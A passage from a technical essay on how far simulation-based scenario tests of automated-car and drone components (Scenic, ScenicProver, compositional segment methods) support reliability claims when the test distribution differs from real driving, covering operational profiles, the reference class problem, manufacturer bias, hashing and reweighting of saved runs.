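The fourth premise can fail whenever the manufacturer releases an update. Vin and colleagues note that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the system as a whole. Their tool tests parts separately, so engineers can keep the results for unchanged parts. Even a repair needs new evidence, because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less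 reliable a bad fix can make the software.

Testing every update also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. If a company releases 20 updates and each bound has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 82%.

### How closely the program has to match

The second premise is never literally true, because no program reproduces a city's traffic exactly. The argument still holds if the average pass rate is nearly the same under both distributions. For example, errors in the colours of other cars do not matter if the component measures distance by radar.

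The amount of distribution error a company can tolerate depends on its claim. If its system scores 99.9% and it claims 99%, it can tolerate an error of up to 0.9 percentage points. A claim of one failure in a million situations leaves room for almost no error.

Situations that the scenario program cannot generate, such as a police officer directing traffic, are a particular danger. Suppose they make up 0.5% of real situations. The test provides no evidence about them, so the real pass rate could be as low as 99.4% even if the program were perfect in every other respect.

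When a proof covers only some situations, the overall score still depends on the program's priors. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues' tool counted about 35% of the program's scenes as passes without simulating them. These scenes had no rain or snow and a car in front at least 1.8 metres wide, so the sensor guarantees and a proof covered them. The 35% comes from the program's priors for weather and car width. In a snowier place with narrower cars, fewer situations would count as proved, and the overall score would probably be lower.

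There may also be no single deployment distribution to match. A manufacturer can sell the same car to one owner who drives a taxi at night and another who commutes on a motorway. If 99% of owners had a pass rate of 99.95%, the other 1% had a pass rate of 95%, and everyone drove equally often, the fleet would average 99.9%. An insurer covering the whole fleet could use that average, but it would badly mislead the owners whose pass rate is 95%.

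Nobody can completely check before launch that the program matches the traffic the cars will meet, because the forecast is about future driving. Recordings can show that a program fits last year's traffic, but the company then has to assume that traffic will stay similar and that its own choices about where and when the cars operate will not change the mix of situations they meet.

### More runs cannot correct the program

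The confidence level applies only to the first step of this argument. A 99% confidence level accounts for the possibility of an unlucky sample from the program distribution, but not for the possibility that the prior is wrong.

Running more simulations can replace a correct claim about the road with a false one. If it rains in 5% of the program's scenes but in 30% of real driving, the braking component has a satisfaction probability of 99.66% under the program and 98.43% on the road.

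| Simulated runs | Typical number of failures | Lower bound at 99% confidence | True of the program? | True of the road? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 95.5% | yes | yes |
| 10,000 | 35 | 99.5% | yes | no |
| 1,000,000 | 3,450 | 99.64% | yes | no |

The bound from 100 runs holds for the road only because it is weak. As the number of runs grows, the bound approaches 99.66%, and further runs will not bring it back down to 98.43%.

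### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before scenario programs existed. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as a specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies. A cash machine's profile might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance enquiries and 5% transfers. A tester chooses test cases in these proportions, records how long the software runs between failures, and continues until a statistical model shows that the failure rate is low enough.

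Musa and Ackerman expect engineers to work out the profile with customers and users, if necessary by studying existing systems. They say a buyer who wants to check a supplier's reliability claim should draw tests at random from the profile "that you and the supplier have agreed on". In their example, the target is 0.1 failures per hour of computing time. After failures at 8 and 16 hours, the buyer cannot yet decide, but if the third comes only after 62 hours, the buyer can accept the software.

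The last step is to compare the result with failures in the field. Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into the product so that customers can report how much they use it and how often it fails. For an automated car, this comparison would test the second and third premises together, but only after the car was on the road.

Musa and Ackerman allow testers to depart from the operational profile to save time. By avoiding repetitive tests, one project found failures at twice the rate expected in use, so they halve its measured failure rate. This works like a crude importance weight, because it corrects every failure equally even though the faster testing may have raised the rate of some kinds of failure much more than others.

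A scenario program extends a profile to surroundings that react to the system being tested. The traffic around an automated car depends partly on how the car drives, whereas the mix of transactions at a cash machine hardly depends on its software.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993, they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could compare how demanding the environments were. A scenario program makes such predictions partly possible, since a tester can record the pass rate in each kind of situation and then combine those rates in different proportions for different environments.

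### How much a wrong profile matters

Studies have reached different conclusions about how much errors in the operational profile affect reliability estimates. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, represented programs as randomly generated flow graphs, introduced errors into their profiles and applied four reliability models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used software with known faults, so they could compare the estimates with the true reliability. Errors in the profile did not greatly affect the predictions, though this depended on how accurately the software had been tested.

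Both studies concern models that forecast how software improves while engineers remove its faults. During that process, a wrong profile can affect both which faults the testers find and how much the remaining faults matter. A scenario program usually tests a component that stays fixed, which makes the effect simpler. The score changes in proportion to the probability moved from dry scenes to rainy ones, and it would not change if the component did equally well in all situations.

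One possible reason the studies disagree is that the effect of a wrong usage profile depends on which kinds of use the remaining faults affect. If the faults affect all kinds of use about equally, a wrong profile has little effect on the estimate. If most of them affect one rare kind of use, the estimate depends heavily on how rare the tester thinks that use is. Safety failures in driving are often concentrated in rare situations like this.

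### Very high reliability

Civil aircraft have to meet a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend the number as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Their objection is that nobody can demonstrate it by testing. If an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate the probability that it will survive another t hours as

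t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless there were already strong grounds for believing that the software was that reliable.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, they calculate that the first failure would take 114 years on average, even with 10,000 copies running at once. They note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10 copies.

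Large-scale simulation weakens the argument about time. A million simulated copies, each running ten times faster than real time, would accumulate the necessary 10 billion hours in about six weeks. But Butler and Finelli's life tests take place under actual operating conditions, which a simulation replaces with a program. If the program left out a situation that arises once in 100 million hours and causes a failure one time in ten, that situation alone would account for the entire permitted rate of one failure per billion hours. To rule out such omissions, the program's author would need to know about events that no set of recordings is long enough to contain.

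More modest claims are easier to defend. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing can readily support a claim that a braking component passes 99% of motorway situations, provided there are good data on those situations.

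### Two honest teams

Two teams could test the same car for "city driving", using the same recordings and the same perfect simulator, and correctly report different satisfaction probabilities, such as 99.9% and 98%.

One team's program draws a random minute from a taxi's working day, including minutes on quiet streets at night. Another team's program draws a random encounter between the same taxi and another road user. In 1,000 minutes of driving, the taxi has 50 encounters, each in a different minute, and 40 of them are at busy junctions. The taxi fails only at busy junctions, in 2.5% of its encounters there, which is one failure in the 1,000 minutes. The failure probability is therefore 1 in 1,000 under the first program and 1 in 50 under the second.

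Under a rule that requires success in 99% of cases, the first team would approve the car and the second would reject it, even though both results imply the same failure rate over time. Anyone who knows the number of encounters per minute can convert one result into the other. A rule that sets a maximum number of failures per hour would lead both teams to the same verdict.

No such conversion exists for other disagreements, such as whether "city driving" includes winter and the ring road. Measurement can't settle these, because the right definition depends on who will use the probability and for what. A city council licensing a summer shuttle service could reasonably choose a different definition from a national regulator.

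### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, under which the problem arises when a case belongs to several overlapping classes, none of which contains another, and the event in question has a different frequency in each.

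In one of their examples, only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we count him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Nobody else at the rodeo was both Canadian and a scout, so there is no record for that more specific class.

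The component might pass 99.9% of city situations, 98% of left turns and 95% of rainy runs, which leaves it unclear which rate applies to a car turning left in the city at dusk in the rain. Simulation helps because a tester can generate thousands of runs with exactly that combination and measure their pass rate. Fremont and colleagues point out that conditions that are rare in the real world are no harder to generate than common ones. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the situations and how much weight to give each one in the overall score.

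Treating the probability as a degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023) argues this about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, in reply to Jonathan Fuller's proposal to interpret probabilities as beliefs about individual patients. A doctor who does so must still decide which objective considerations should determine the belief, and an engineer who forms a belief about the car's next left turn must make the same choice.

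Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about models that make many predictions. If two models often disagree, a researcher can collect the cases on which they disagree and compare the predictions with what happened. At least one model will be wrong and can then be improved. For example, if one model gives a pass rate of 99.9% for a group of trips and another gives 98%, they predict 0.5 and 10 failures in 500 trips, so a fairly small sample would usually show which is closer.

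This would help if both teams had forecast the pass rate for the same fleet, counted in the same way. It cannot settle the dispute between the two honest teams, who agree about what the car will do in every situation. Roth and Tolbert assume a single distribution of cases, but the teams disagree about which distribution to use.

### When the manufacturer writes the test

A manufacturer that writes both the component and the scenario program can raise the component's score without improving the component. If the component passes 98% of runs, the manufacturer can raise the score to 99% by adding an equal number of scenes that the component always passes, such as driving on an empty road. Every scene in the new program could still be realistic. The manufacturer could also write ten defensible programs and publish only the one with the best result.

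Bias can be unintentional. Engineers who never think of a loose horse on the road will probably leave it out of both the component's training data and the test program.

An independent author would have no reason to favor the component, but might overlook the same situations as the manufacturer. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same software. The versions failed together more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because the teams made similar errors and partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Two people writing scenario programs could both forget the horse for similar reasons.

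The buyer and the supplier could instead agree on a distribution, as Musa and Ackerman propose. That works well for a telephone switch, where most failures harm the buyer. With an automated car, pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk but have no part in the agreement, which is a good reason to involve a regulator.

Publishing the program would let outsiders inspect the priors and generate scenes, but they could not repeat the test without the component, which manufacturers are unlikely to give away. A manufacturer could tune its component to a published program. This does little harm where the program resembles real driving, but it makes the score misleading where it doesn't. A regulator could publish most of the program and keep some scenarios secret.

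Manufacturers could also report results for each condition separately. Fremont and colleagues already recommend writing a scenario for each condition and testing the system on each. Readers might then see that a component passes 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones, and weight the two rates by how often it rains in their own city. Whoever writes the scenario still chooses what happens within each condition, so "rain" might consist mostly of drizzle on empty roads.

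Reporting each condition separately also takes more runs. To show a pass rate of 99.9% in each of ten conditions, with 99% confidence in all ten results together, a tester could use 99.9% confidence for each. That takes 6,905 runs without a failure per condition, or about 69,000 in total, compared with 4,603 for a single overall result.

### What a program hash leaves open

Reviewers also need to know exactly which program produced a result. ScenicProver's log for the braking test lists the scenario as `highway.scenic` with the hash 2255290405. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost always changes if someone edits the data. Vin and colleagues do not specify what data they hash. For the combined result from proof and simulation, the log gives "NONE" for both the program's name and its hash, but repeats the hash beside the simulated part.

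If the hash covers only the text of the Scenic file, several things could change the test without changing the hash:

- the map, which is usually a separate file
- the libraries that supply default positions, car models and driver behaviour
- the versions of Scenic and the simulator
- parameters that the tester sets on the command line
- the script that decides what happens to rejected runs

A tester could hash each of these separately, or package all the software together and hash the package. The component also needs a hash, because without one nobody can confirm the fourth premise.

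The length of the hash matters if someone might cheat. The values in Vin and colleagues' logs are small enough to fit in 32 bits. If that is the full length, a manufacturer could prepare an easy program and a hard one with the same hash. By making about 65,000 harmless variations of each, for example by changing unused values, it would have roughly a 63% chance of finding a matching pair. A modern cryptographic hash, typically 256 bits long, makes this practically impossible.

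With a secure hash, a manufacturer could also prove that it had not altered the program after seeing the results. It would send the program's hash to the regulator before testing and reveal the program afterwards. The regulator would have to require results for every registered program, to prevent the manufacturer from registering ten and revealing only the best.

Saved scenes are useful but do not replace the program. According to Scenic's *Using Scenic Programmatically*, a saved scene contains only the sampled random values, and Scenic takes everything else from the original file. Scenic also does not guarantee that saved scenes will work across major versions. An auditor who wants to repeat a test years later therefore needs the original program and Scenic version as well as the saved scenes.

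### The case for an explicit program

Every test draws its inputs from some distribution, even if nobody describes the test as statistical. A company that reports ten million test kilometres has sampled the routes, hours and weather that its managers chose. If it publishes only the total, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars drove most of that distance on empty motorways.

A scenario program makes such choices visible. A critic can point to the line `wet = Discrete({0: 0.8, 1: 0.2})` and object that 20% is far too high for Phoenix. The company can either answer with data or change the number and rerun the test. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues more generally that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

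A short program can still depend on many assumptions that don't appear in its text. Fremont and colleagues generate bumper-to-bumper traffic with about 20 lines of Scenic, but those lines use a library, and few regulators will read all the library's code. The manufacturer could publish a summary of the scenes it tested, with the shares of each road type, speed range and kind of weather, so that a traffic engineer who has never used Scenic can compare them with local records.

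## How results change when the mix of situations changes

A company that kept separate results for wet and dry scenes can change the share of rain in its scenario program and combine those results in the new proportions, without running the whole test again. Two methods built around Scenic programs split a distribution into such parts. ScenicProver divides scenes by conditions such as the weather, while an extension of VerifAI divides a drive into stretches of road. The published results of both are detailed enough to be recalculated for a different mix of situations.

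### Bounds from tests, proofs and assumptions

ScenicProver handles all evidence through what Vin and colleagues call a verification procedure. The procedure takes a distribution over traces and a confidence level c, and returns a number p. It is sound for a contract if, with probability at least c, p is no higher than the satisfaction probability. The evidence can take three forms:

- A test draws a fixed number of traces, counts the passes and returns the Clopper-Pearson bound.
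- A proof returns 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise.
- An assumption returns whatever probability the user enters, at a confidence the user also chooses.

When the distribution of scenarios changes, a proven property still holds with probability 1, but a test result may no longer be valid. An assumption such as "the brakes work in 99% of runs" also depends on a distribution, even if nobody has written down which one.

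If a system needs two parts to work, and their bounds are p₁ and p₂, the tool gives the whole system a bound of

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is the union bound. The previous section used it to get the braking result from failure rates of up to 4.41% for the distance sensing and 1% for the brakes. If the brakes failed only when the distance was wrong, the total would be 4.41%. If the failures were independent, it would be 5.37%, and if they never coincided, 5.41%. The union bound uses 5.41%, so it holds however the failures overlap. But p₁ and p₂ must refer to the same distribution, so a new prior can invalidate either of them.

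### Splitting scenes by their conditions

Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule called the weak merge, for a system that has different evidence under different conditions. Let s be the probability, under the program, that some condition holds. If the system passes with probability at least p₁ when it holds and at least p₂ when it doesn't, the combined bound is

s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p₂.

This is the rain calculation from the first section, with lower bounds in place of known pass rates. The prior enters through s.

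Calculating s exactly can be difficult, so the version implemented in ScenicProver avoids it. The tool draws scenes from the whole program, counts a scene as a pass if a proof covers it, and simulates the rest. It then calculates one Clopper-Pearson bound from all the results. This saves simulation time only if the tool can identify a covered scene from its starting state, which is possible for weather that stays constant during the run but not for a condition such as "the lead car never brakes hard".

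### How the braking study used the split

The simulated car in the braking study uses a radar, a laser and a camera to measure the distance to the car in front, and takes the median of the three readings. The radar's guarantee applies if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide. With narrower cars, the radar sometimes overestimates the distance. The laser's guarantee applies when there is no rain or snow, since either can make it underestimate the distance. The camera has no guarantee, and its readings include a little random noise.

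If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median of the three readings is too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues used Lean to prove the property of the median that this requires. Scenes that meet the conditions for both the radar and the laser therefore count as passes.

Scenes with a proof made up 2,152 of the 6,329 in the log, or 34% (the paper's text gives 35%). The tool spent its eight hours simulating the others. Of the runs that were not rejected, 3,446 passed and 197 failed, which gives a lower bound of 93.34% on the pass rate for scenes without a proof, at 99.9% confidence.

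For the whole braking contract, the split test reached a bound of 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for a conventional test of the same length, both at 99.8% confidence. The split test's bound had already reached 93.27% after 15 minutes, but fell to 93.10% after an hour.

### The same brakes with a different prior

The sensor guarantees make p₁ equal to 1, so the bound for the distance sensing is

s + 0.9334 (1 − s) = 0.9334 + 0.0666 s.

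Subtracting one percentage point for the brakes gives the bound for the whole contract.

| Share of scenes covered by the guarantees | Bound for distance sensing | Bound for the whole contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| 34% (the study) | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| 80% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

A regulator who required a bound of at least 95% would reject the car if the guarantees covered 34% of scenes and accept it if they covered 40%. Vin and colleagues do not give separate priors for weather and car width, but if half the scenes had clear weather and, independently, 68% had a wide enough car, the guarantees would cover 34% of scenes. If the share with clear weather rose to 60%, coverage would rise to 40.8% and the bound to 95.1%, with no change to the car and no new simulation.

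This calculation assumes that the pass rate within each part stays the same. But the scenes without a proof include some with bad weather, some with a narrow car and some with both, and a new prior can change their proportions.

Suppose the distance sensing passes 97% of runs where only one of the two guarantees applies and 84% of runs where neither does. If half the scenes are clear and 32% of cars are narrow, it passes 93.8% of the scenes the proof doesn't cover. If the test moves to a city where 90% of cars are narrow, the proof covers only 5% of scenes. Reusing the 93.8% would give an overall pass rate of 94.2%, but the correct figure is 91.3%, because far more scenes now combine bad weather with a narrow car. Recording a separate result for each combination of weather and car width would avoid the error.

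The one-point allowance for the brakes may also change. If the brakes slow the car as intended in 99.5% of dry runs and 97% of wet ones, their overall success rate is the assumed 99% when 20% of runs are wet. It would fall to 98% if 60% were wet.

### Sensor guarantees that do not fit the results

The split test never simulated the scenes covered by the sensor guarantees, because Vin and colleagues assumed the guarantees hold. The conventional test did simulate such scenes, using a program with the same name and hash, and its results do not fit that assumption.

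If the distance sensing never failed in the covered 34% of scenes, and failed in 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%) in the rest, it should fail in about 3.6% of all runs. In the conventional test it failed in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. To produce it, the sensing would have to fail in about 7.5% of runs in the supposedly safe scenes, a higher rate than in the difficult ones.

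The two tests also give incompatible bounds on the satisfaction probability of the distance sensing. The conventional test gives an upper bound of about 95.1% at 99.9% confidence, while the split test gives a lower bound of 95.59%.

Vin and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch. The simulated sensors may make errors above 0.1 metres even in the conditions where the guarantees should apply. The tests may also have differed in some way that the hash does not capture. The simplest interpretation is that the distance sensing fails about equally often in all conditions, since 5.4% and 6.1% are close enough to differ by chance. In that case, the share of covered scenes would barely affect the true satisfaction probability, and the bounds in the table would be wrong for this simulator.

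The rules for combining evidence are still valid, because they guarantee a correct bound only if their assumptions are true. But a tester should use a little of the budget to check those assumptions. If the covered scenes really failed 7.5% of the time, 100 simulated runs would have had a more than 99.9% chance of revealing at least one failure.

The check matters most when the guarantees cover most of the scenes. If the distance sensing passed 98% of covered scenes instead of all of them, its bound would fall from 94.0% to 93.8% with 10% of scenes covered, but from 98.7% to 97.1% with 80% covered.

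### A drone with no failures

In the other case study, a drone inspects a wall and must stay more than 1 metre from both the wall and the floor. It estimates its position in two ways, by satellite navigation and by combining camera images with motion sensor data. The satellite estimate is rated for good reception, and the camera and motion sensor estimate is rated for a horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second. Vin and colleagues assume that each estimate is within 0.3 metres of the true position under its rated conditions.

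The drone's controller uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle and aims to stay 3.2 metres away. A Lean proof shows that the drone keeps its distance under the rated conditions, provided it also responds to commands as assumed in moderate wind.

The proof covered 1,980 of 3,718 scenes, or 53%. The tool simulated the other 1,738, and all passed. The resulting bound is 99.81% at 99.9% confidence, compared with 99.61% for the conventional test, in which all 1,752 runs passed. Neither test had any failures, so the whole improvement comes from the larger number of scenes that count as passes.

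In scenes the proof does not cover, the bound on the drone's failure rate is about 0.40%. Multiplying this by the share of such scenes gives an overall failure bound of 0.36% if the proof covers 10% of scenes and 0.08% if it covers 80%. The lower bound on the success rate therefore rises from 99.64% to 99.92%, or only 0.28 percentage points, whereas the braking bound changes by 4.7 points over the same range. But the drone's failure bound still falls by a factor of 4.5, which would matter to an operator planning thousands of flights.

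### Testing a drive one segment at a time

A scenario program may also specify a sequence of events, such as a straight road followed by an intersection. Simulating every possible sequence from beginning to end wastes time if many contain the same intersection.

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, split such drives into segments. They simulate the first segment, save the cars' final positions and directions, and start the next segment from them. In their experiment, one car had to follow another at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. The lead car turned left, went straight or turned right at an intersection with equal probability.

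The following car passed every run of the approach road, then 91% of left turns, 90% of runs straight ahead and 88% of right turns. These last three rates average 90%, compared with 88% in a conventional test of the whole drive. When the parts of the drive were tested separately, the distribution of end states settled in about a quarter as many simulation steps as in the conventional test.

In a harder version, the cars first met either a wall blocking half the road or three oil barrels, with equal probability. They passed 63% of the runs with a wall and 94% of those with barrels. Combining these with the intersection results gives a pass rate of 73% for the whole drive.

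With separate results, a reader can recalculate the score for a different mix. If walls made up 10% of the obstacles, the score would be about 84%, and at 90% it would be about 61%. These estimates assume the type of obstacle does not affect how the cars later reach the intersection. The 63% comes from only 41 runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%.

### Joining segments with weights

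Yalcinkaya and colleagues' method works only for requirements that a tester can check at each moment separately, such as a minimum distance. It doesn't work for a rule against driving slowly for more than three consecutive steps, because a car could drive slowly for the last two steps of one segment and the first two steps of the next. Both segments would pass on their own even though the whole drive breaks the rule.

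Pomalapally and colleagues solve this with a monitor that tracks the requirement across segments. For the slow-driving rule, the monitor's state is either the number of consecutive slow steps so far or "violated". The method calculates the probability of each state at the end of one segment, then updates those probabilities using traces from the next segment.

It also has to correct for how the cars enter each segment, because it simulates all the road types independently. Let ι(x) be the density of starting state x in the intersection tests, and o(x) the density of that state among cars leaving the straight road with a given monitor state. Each intersection trace then gets the importance weight

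o(x) / ι(x).

Pomalapally and colleagues estimate both densities by kernel density estimation.

Suppose half the intersection tests start above 10 metres per second, but 80% of cars leave the straight road above that speed. To match that mix, each fast test gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each slow test gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the car passes 98% of slow tests and 90% of fast ones, the weighting lowers its pass rate at the intersection from 94% to 91.6%.

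Random choices are simpler because the method only takes the weighted average of the branches' results, as in the first section. When segments run in a random order, it averages over all possible orders. This becomes slow for long lists, since three segments have 6 orders and five have 120.

A tester may not know the order in which scenarios will occur. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson et al., 2025) gives proof rules that bound the probability of an error for any order of scenarios. The paper applies its analysis to models of an aircraft taxiing by camera and a small racing car that uses a laser sensor.

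### How accurate the joined results are

Pomalapally and colleagues compared their method with direct simulation on all 28 pairings of seven routes with four requirements. Direct simulation used 1,000 traces for each route, and the new method used 1,000 for each type of road segment. The two methods' estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 11.6 in the worst case. The table shows some of the results.

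| Requirement | Route | Direct | Joined segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long slow driving | curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| No long slow driving | straight, then intersection | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| At most one near-stop | curve, straight, intersection, straight | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Sustained steering at some point | straight, then three segments in random order | 31.0% | 42.6% |

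For the two requirements that forbid something, the joined estimate was higher than the direct one in nine of the ten tests on routes with a fixed order. These tests share many traces, so they are not independent, but a method that tends to overestimate safety is a poor basis for approving a car. The joined results also have no confidence bound. A tester could use them to decide which routes to examine, then simulate the important ones directly.

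In another experiment, direct simulation had 15 minutes and the new method had 15 minutes for each type of segment. The new method produced 14.6 times as many traces on average, partly because of the extra time and partly because single segments are shorter. Its estimates differed by an average of 2.9 points from their values in the 1,000-trace experiment, compared with 3.9 points for direct simulation.

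Pomalapally and colleagues measured each method against its own earlier result, so that comparison shows how quickly each estimate settles but does not show that the joined estimates are closer to the truth. When the four segment types had to share a single 15-minute budget, the advantage disappeared, with average deviations of 3.8 and 3.9 points.

The remaining benefit is that the same simulation traces can be reused for any number of routes. Testing four types of segment for 15 minutes each takes an hour of simulation, whereas testing 100 routes directly for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours.

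The joined estimates for the slow-driving rule show the same puzzle as the direct scores in the first section. If all routes shared the same intersection traces, the 70.7% estimate for a straight followed by an intersection would limit the estimate for the route with a random choice to at most 90.2%, but that estimate is 95.8%. In the 15-minute experiment, the routes with random choices also had only 312 traces available, while the others had more than 12,000. The routes with random choices probably used different, slower simulations, which might explain both puzzles.

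### When the segments do not fit together

The weights can correct for a difference between two distributions only where the distributions overlap. Suppose the intersection tests start at speeds from 5 to 12 metres per second, while cars leave the straight road at speeds from 10 to 20, with all speeds in each range equally likely. Only 20% of the cars leave at a speed that the intersection tests include.

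Suppose the car passes 98% of runs that start at up to 12 metres per second and 80% of faster ones. If four in five runs at the intersection start faster than that, its true pass rate there is 83.6%. A tester who divides the weighted passes by the sum of the weights would get 98%, because every available trace started at 12 metres per second or less. Kernel density estimation can hide this lack of coverage because its bell curves never reach zero, so it assigns some probability density to states that no test contained.

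Pomalapally and colleagues attribute their largest error, 11.6 points on the route with a random order, to poor overlap. In the direct simulation, each segment began exactly where the previous one ended, and the weights did not fully reproduce this. They recommend varying the starting conditions to improve the overlap, and they tested intersections of different shapes with different initial speeds and headings.

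Speed and heading may not be enough to describe how a car enters a segment. In heavy traffic, the state also includes the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and kernel density estimation becomes unreliable with so many quantities. The method also assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state. A controller that remembers a cyclist it saw before the intersection would behave differently if the simulation started at the intersection with an empty memory.

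### What can be reused after the program changes

For many changes to a program, a tester can reuse saved runs, provided each one includes its random values as well as its result.

| Change | What the tester can reuse | What needs new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| More or less rain | All runs, with new weights | Nothing, if there are enough wet and dry runs |
| New probabilities for the branches of a random choice | The results of each branch | Branches that the old program never chose |
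| A new distribution of speeds within the old range | All runs, with new weights | Speeds that were rare before and are common now |
| A wider range of speeds | Runs within the old range | Speeds outside it |
| A stricter requirement on scenes | Runs that meet it | Nothing, if enough runs remain |
| A looser requirement on scenes | All runs, as part of the new mix | Scenes that the old requirement excluded |
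| A new rule for how other drivers react | Proofs that hold for any traffic | Runs that the rule could affect |
| A new version of the component | Proofs and tests of unchanged parts, if their conditions still apply | Runs that involve the new version |

If a Scenic program uses `do choose` to pick scenarios at random, the tester has to recalculate the mix for each kind of location, because not every scenario is possible everywhere.

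When the distribution of speeds changes, the existing runs need importance weights. If a tester has 10,000 runs with speeds spread evenly from 5 to 25 metres per second and wants the result for evenly spread braking distances, the weight at speed v is v/15, which ranges from 1/3 to 5/3. By the rule of thumb from the section on counted runs, the weighted sample gives about as much precision as 8,700 new runs. For evenly spread times to drive 100 metres, the weights range from 0.2 to 5, and the sample is equivalent to only about 4,800 new runs.

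Clopper-Pearson does not apply to weighted runs, but a tester who keeps the conditions separate can still get a valid bound. Suppose the braking component from the first section fails in 5 of 5,000 dry runs and 250 of 5,000 wet ones. At 99.5% confidence each, the lower bounds are 99.72% and 94.1%. For any share of rain r, the weak merge then gives an overall bound of

0.9972 (1 − r) + 0.941 r,

with a confidence of about 99%. The bound is 99.4% with 5% rain and 98.6% with 20%, and it meets a 99% requirement up to a rain share of about 12.8%. The component actually meets the requirement up to 18.4%, so the tester would need more runs to support a claim for the shares in between.

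Reweighting existing runs cannot replace new simulation when the change affects what happens during a run. If every simulated driver brakes at a distance of 5 metres, the traces contain no information about drivers who brake at 3 metres. If the program had drawn that distance at random from 2 to 8 metres, the tester could give more weight to the runs with late-braking drivers. A wide range in the original program makes its results easier to reuse, but each situation gets fewer runs.

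## Claims that hold when the prior is uncertain

Reweighting saved runs gives the right score for a new mix of situations if the tester knows that mix. Before a launch, the tester may know only that rain will make up between 5% and 30% of driving. A claim can still hold for every mix within such limits, but it has to be weaker than the test result.

### Three bounds on the effect of a wrong distribution

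As before, D is the distribution under the program, D′ is the distribution in deployment, and P and P′ are the corresponding satisfaction probabilities. A situation x includes the behaviour of other road users. The bounds below assume that the simulator computes the outcome of each situation correctly.

The total variation distance between the distributions is

e = ½ Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|.

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of situations. Turning D into D′ means moving a share e of the probability from some situations to others. At worst, the component always passes the situations that lose probability and always fails the ones that gain it, so

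P′ ≥ P − e.

A test result of 99.9% with e = 0.02 therefore supports a claim of only 97.9%.

Another bound uses a ratio. If no situation is more than L times as likely in deployment as under the program, each one adds at most L times as much to the failure probability:

1 − P′ ≤ L · (1 − P).

With L = 5, a failure probability of 0.1% rises to at most 0.5%.

No finite L exists if deployment includes situations that the program cannot generate. Suppose these make up a share u of deployment and the rest follows the program distribution. The component might fail in all of them, so

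P′ ≥ (1 − u) · P.

A tester can combine the last two bounds. With u = 0.01 and L = 5 for the remaining situations, a result of 99.9% supports a claim of 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.5%. If P comes from a finite sample, the tester can replace it with its Clopper-Pearson lower bound, and the confidence level stays the same.

| Failure probability in the test | Upper bound with e = 0.02 | With L = 5 | With u = 0.02 |
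|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 2.98% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 2.10% |
| 0.0001% | 2.0001% | 0.0005% | 2.0001% |

The ratio suits rare failures because it raises the claimed failure probability by at most a factor of L. With L = 5, a claim of one failure in a million weakens only to five in a million, even though the two distributions can be as much as 0.8 apart in total variation. The same claim would need e to be below one in a million.

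The braking component, which passes 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones, shows how loose the bounds can be. If rain rises from 5% to 30% of runs, e is 0.25 and L is 6. Starting from a score of 99.66%, the first bound guarantees only 74.7% and the second 97.9%, while the true score is 98.43%. The first bound is low because it allows for a component that fails every rainy run. A tester who knows that all pass rates lie between 95% and 99.9% can instead subtract e times the difference of 4.9 percentage points from the original score, which gives 98.43%.

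### Why e, L and u are hard to establish

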